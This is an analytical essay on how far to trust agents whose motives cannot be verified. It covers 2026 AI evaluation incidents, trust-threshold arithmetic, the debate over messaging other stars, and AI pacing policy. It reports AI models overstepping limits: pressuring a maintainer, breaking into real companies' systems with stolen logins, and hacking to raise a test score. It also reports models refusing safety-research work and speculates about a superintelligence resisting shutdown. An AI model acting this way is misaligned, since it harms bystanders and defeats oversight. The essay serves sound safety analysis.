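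Different models can also behave very differently when given the same task. UK AISI ran the exercise behind its July incident 122 times and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Only one of the other 79 runs included any, and that run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The gap is too large to be due to chance, though it may reflect differences in ability as well as in motive. Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations showed that Mythos 5 is not the only model with this problem.

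### Targeting, indifference and care in current models

Some of this conduct counts as targeting, even though nothing suggests ill will. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 put pressure on a software maintainer because it needed his approval to reach its goal. In the other incident, the companies whose machines installed its malicious software were bystanders at first, since the model was trying to reach its assigned target. Once it used one company's login details to enter that company's database, it was acting against the company on purpose. Current models can thus target people for purely instrumental reasons, including while trying to finish an assigned exercise.

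Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Its investigators looked for this in the incidents they studied in depth and found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* likewise reports no confirmed sabotage when four leading models worked as coding assistants on safety research, although two Claude models often refused to take part. These results are mainly evidence against crude or careless hidden goals, which would probably have shown up somewhere in so many pages of reasoning.

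There is less evidence that models positively care about people. The most encouraging case is an internal research model at Anthropic that broke into outside accounts, worked out that they were real, and stopped at once. But when investigators reran that moment, the model usually continued the attack. Concern for people that only sometimes prevails is still different from indifference, though people can't rely on it.

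How often a model does harm depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no incident as serious as the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs. In UK AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations about one time in five. Very few of the 481 million records can have combined internet access, an instruction to hack something and a task that was very hard to finish by permitted means. The low overall rate is good news about ordinary use, but we can't assume it would hold for a system given long, difficult tasks where breaking the rules would help.

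Models do not seem to behave steadily worse as they become more capable. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm in about 30% of runs of the simulated incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement. But Anthropic's checks before release had not shown how serious the problem with Mythos 5 was. A more capable model that was equally reckless would also find more ways to finish a task that harm other people, and it might be better at recognising tests.

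The evidence is weakest for the situation that worries people most, in which an AI no longer needs humans and could defeat them. Current models have never been in that position. UK AISI contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it because the people running the test could still switch the agents off.

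## How should people act when they cannot verify an agent's motives?

People already have to decide how much access to give AI systems and whether to send messages to other stars. They can't wait until they are certain about motives, but they can ask how likely hostility would have to be for the expected harm of trust to outweigh the expected benefit.

### When does trust pay?

Suppose people can either trust an agent or refuse to deal with it. Trusting a friendly agent gains them *B*, trusting a hostile one loses them *L*, and refusing leaves them where they were. "Hostile" here includes an indifferent agent that would do the same damage in passing. If the agent is hostile with probability *q*, trust is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* on average, which is more than zero only when

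*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

A tourist who wants a photograph worth $5 to her should hand a stranger her $500 phone only if the chance of theft is below about 1%. If the possible loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. A doubt about motives that is too small to matter when handing over a phone can therefore be reason enough not to trust an agent that could do irreparable damage.

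### What does a test add?

Suppose 5% of agents are hostile, and a test catches 80% of the hostile ones but wrongly flags 10% of the friendly ones. Out of 10,000 agents, 500 are hostile and 9,500 are friendly. The test passes 100 of the hostile agents and 8,550 of the friendly ones, so an agent that passes has a 100 in 8,650 chance of being hostile, or about 1.2%.

Before the test, trusting the agent was worthwhile only if the possible loss was less than 19 times the gain. After a pass, that limit rises to about 85 times. But when the loss is 1,000 times the gain, a 1.2% probability that the agent is hostile is still more than ten times too high. To bring the probability below 0.1% with a single pass, the test would have to catch more than 98% of hostile agents. About 70% of the agents that fail the test are friendly, so failing does not prove that an agent is hostile.

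Three passes in a row would lower the probability that the agent is hostile to about 0.06%, but only if each test had an independent 80% chance of catching a hostile agent. If hostile agents passed the first test because they recognised it, they will probably recognise the next one too, and the probability will stay near 1.2% however often people repeat the test.

### What the simple model leaves out

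People usually lose something by refusing to trust an agent. They may miss a cure for a disease, or a less careful rival may deal with the agent instead. Refusal can also provoke an agent that would have been peaceful, as in the Hobbesian trap. If refusing causes a loss of *C*, the threshold rises to (*B* + *C*) / (*B* + *L*). *L* should include only the extra damage that trust makes possible, because a hostile agent may be able to do much of its damage without being trusted. The table starts from a loss of 1,000 times the gain and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

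| Situation | Trust pays if the chance of hostility is below |
|---|---|
| The simple model | 0.1% |
| A hostile agent could do 90% of the damage without being trusted | 1.0% |
| Refusing loses 15 times *B* | 1.6% |
| A friendly agent would provide the gain 100 times over | 9.1% |
| Restrictions halve the gain but remove 99% of the loss | 4.8% |
| The same restrictions have a 1% chance of failing completely | 2.5% |

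An agent with a 1.2% chance of being hostile would be worth dealing with in the last four of these situations. The row about repeated dealings assumes the possible loss stays the same, which may be false if people come to depend on the agent and give it more power each year.

Extending trust in small steps offers only limited protection. If each step offers a thousandth of the gain and risks a thousandth of the loss, the threshold is still 0.1%. Steps let people stop after a bad one, which protects them well against a careless or impatient agent, but not against a patient one. People are safer if they can take back access at every stage and if no step is much larger than the ones before it.

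### Should people send messages to other stars?

Listening for signals from other civilisations is called SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Deliberately sending messages is called active SETI or METI, and scientists have argued about it for years. The astronomer Douglas Vakoch, who founded METI International, thinks it is too late to hide. According to Nautilus, he argues that any civilisation slightly more advanced than ours could pick up old television programmes such as *I Love Lucy*, so a deliberate message would add no risk and might win friends. In the model's terms, he thinks the extra loss is zero.

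A related argument in The Space Review is that civilisations too far away to detect our stray signals, even with technology millions of years ahead of ours, may also be too far away to do us much harm or good. This argument applies better to the most advanced civilisations than to others, because one with ordinary radio telescopes might miss faint television signals and still notice a powerful beam aimed at it. Vakoch's argument also implies that if a message can make a civilisation that already knows about humans more friendly, it could presumably make one less friendly.

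Critics of METI mostly want a decision before anyone transmits, not permanent silence. One critic, quoted in Nautilus, wants an international discussion, perhaps through the UN Security Council. Another Nautilus article casts doubt on the hope that long-lived civilisations must be peaceful. Cooperation often succeeds among species that share one planet with finite resources, but it may not succeed with strangers from elsewhere. The article also raises the question of whether any one group should speak for everybody.

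In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) argues that we can't rely on gathering more information to settle how risky it is to message extraterrestrials. He presents a proof that the risk is undecidable because the problem reduces to the halting problem in computer science, where no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He concludes that a ban on messaging can't rest solely on a demand for new information. One policy he considers instead is "precautionary malevolence", which assumes that contact would probably do net harm. The Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2023) mentions a more drastic option, camouflaging the signs of technology that make Earth detectable.

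Haqq-Misra's result rules out a guaranteed answer, but people can still act on probabilities. Finding a hundred quiet, inhabited planets, or the ruins of one, would be a good reason to change an estimate. Nobody can recall a message after sending it, and discussing it first adds little delay. A reply from 50 light years away would take a century, so ten years of discussion would lengthen the wait by only a tenth.

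The strongest reason to decide jointly is that otherwise a few optimists can decide for everyone. Suppose messaging extraterrestrials is a bad idea, and 20 groups with suitable transmitters each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it a good one. The chance that at least one of them transmits is 64%. Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem in AI development, where it is known as the unilateralist's curse. Centauri Dreams (2017) discusses a proposal by a writer named Johnson to define a special class of decisions that could create even a slight risk of extinction, with messaging and superintelligent computers as his examples.

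Countries could agree by treaty on how to act when they cannot verify an agent's motives. In The Daily Beast's *We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T* (2023), the astronomer Jason Wright said a treaty should encourage listening for extraterrestrials and discourage broadcasting to them. John Traphagan, who studies the politics of contact, wants all 195 countries to write it together, because the United States in particular might be tempted to take over.

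### What if somebody makes contact first?

In *First, Do Nothing*, the astrobiologist Kelly Smith and Traphagan (2020) argue that the best policy in the first days after contact is passive neutrality, because nobody knows what kind of signal might provoke a hostile response. According to *Is the universe really a 'dark forest' full of hostile aliens*, this means disclosing nothing about who we are and sending no reply, because a reply would give away Earth's location. It also means avoiding defensive behaviour, which would show that humans are familiar with conflict. Smith and Traphagan accept that the aliens could be kind and don't assume that the dark forest hypothesis is true, but they argue that the stakes are too high to guess.

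A rival proposal, *We Come in Peace? A Rational Approach to METI* (2021), recommends telling the aliens that humans are willing to fight irrationally, but only on their own territory. This might deter an invader that humans could hurt. It would achieve nothing against a civilisation too strong to fear humans, and it might alarm one that had come in peace. Doing nothing lets people change their minds later, but it is less attractive if the visitors already know where Earth is and are waiting for an answer, because they might take silence for hostility.

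People would have less time to decide how to act if an object were already in the Solar System. A radio exchange with the nearest star system, 4.4 light years away, would take almost a decade at best, but a nearby probe could respond at once. Loeb (2021), in *Protocol for Contact with Extraterrestrial Equipment*, recommends starting with instruments that only receive and watching how the object reacts to unrelated human activities, then weighing the risks and benefits of different kinds of engagement. In Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, he also suggests finding out what data the probe is collecting. He would try to attract its attention only as a last resort, and wants governments to agree on one policy because mixed messages would make its responses impossible to interpret.

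Watching how the probe reacts to unrelated events is a good idea, partly because it would have less reason to suspect a test. If it ignored wars and followed whales, we would learn something about its interests. But a probe that studied power stations might be planning an attack or just gathering knowledge. Loeb warns against another Trojan Horse, and he ends the same essay by comparing the situation to a Wild West gunfight in which the survivor may be the first to draw. Striking first for that reason would bring back the Hobbesian trap that careful watching is supposed to avoid.

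### What can people do about AI systems?

People can partly change the chance that an AI will be hostile, whereas they cannot change that chance for an alien civilisation before they meet it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

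Developers can limit what a system can affect by keeping it off the internet, restricting its permissions, or requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. This is the only response that works without any knowledge of the system's motives, since effective limits stop a hostile agent and a single-minded one equally well. But the limits have to be properly enforced. Anthropic's models got onto the internet through a configuration error, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Limits also become less dependable as systems become more capable. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it switched on.

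**Delaying more capable systems.** OpenAI paused training after the break-ins by its models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They pointed out that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

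In November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

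These delays are short. Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
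|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | 126 days later |

A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume slowly only if China was determined to race.

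Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. The comparison is persuasive if nothing will reveal the edge before the car goes over. If warning signs do appear, a slower driver has more time to react, although 5 km/h would not add much.

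The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time, which a count of days doesn't measure. Six weeks of security work could matter more than a difference of two or three days in when dangerous capabilities arrive. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

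Outside evaluation is useful because a company that profits from a model has a reason to interpret its test results favourably. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Lifland supports both proposals. Employee-level access could also help evaluators find hidden goals, as it seems to have done in the audit of the model with a planted goal. Even without a theory of the model's motives, evaluators can check whether the company's limits work as described.

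Amodei would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have made people complacent about deterrence.

**Cooperative treatment.** In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) argues that humans should also align themselves with the needs of AI. He sees disturbing echoes of imperialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable machines, and thinks a less one-sided relationship could give humanity a bright future. Good treatment, including legal rights for AI, is most useful with an agent that might otherwise fight humans but still wants something from them.

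People can cooperate with an agent and limit what it can do, up to a point. A developer can keep its promises to a model and take its stated preferences seriously while denying it access to the power grid. The two aims conflict when cooperation means giving the model money, privacy or freedom from shutdown.

I expect that none of these measures will be enough on its own. Limits reduce the harm an agent can do while evaluators look for hidden motives, and delay gives people more time to work on both, but the same competitive pressure may lead people to relax all of them.

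### Should weak arguments for catastrophe drive policy?

Thorstad finds the arguments for catastrophic power-seeking weak and objects to their influence on policy. He cites Britain's 2023 international summit and a California bill aimed largely at hypothetical existential risks. He argues that concern on this scale needs a "correspondingly strong argument". Because money and attention are limited, doubts about speculative threats make work on poverty, global health, climate change or the harm AI is already doing relatively more attractive.

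Rendall and colleagues reply that, given the stakes, it is foolish to ignore the danger even if one thinks it is probably unfounded. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares dismissing the risk to driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first. They add that threats that are hard to imagine are not necessarily improbable, and give viruses before modern medicine as an example.

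The precautionary reply is right that a small probability of harm can justify action, but it needs a limit. Otherwise, if the possible loss is large enough, almost any probability of harm is reason to withhold trust, and any story about extinction that nobody can refute would justify any sacrifice. Caution can also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and a long delay to AI could leave many others in his position.

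It helps to compare the losses a measure would cause with the risk it would remove. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and a measure would remove a tenth of that risk, the measure is worth taking when it would cause less than a thousandth of the losses the catastrophe would. For a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.01%, the limit is a hundredth as high, which may rule out a ten-year pause but still allow locked-down test systems and outside inspectors.

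Thorstad's criticism also applies to some policies much more than others. The case for a worldwide halt depends heavily on predictions about systems that don't exist yet. But AI agents in hacking exercises attacked real companies in 2026, so the case for restricting their internet access during these exercises doesn't depend on instrumental convergence or superintelligence.
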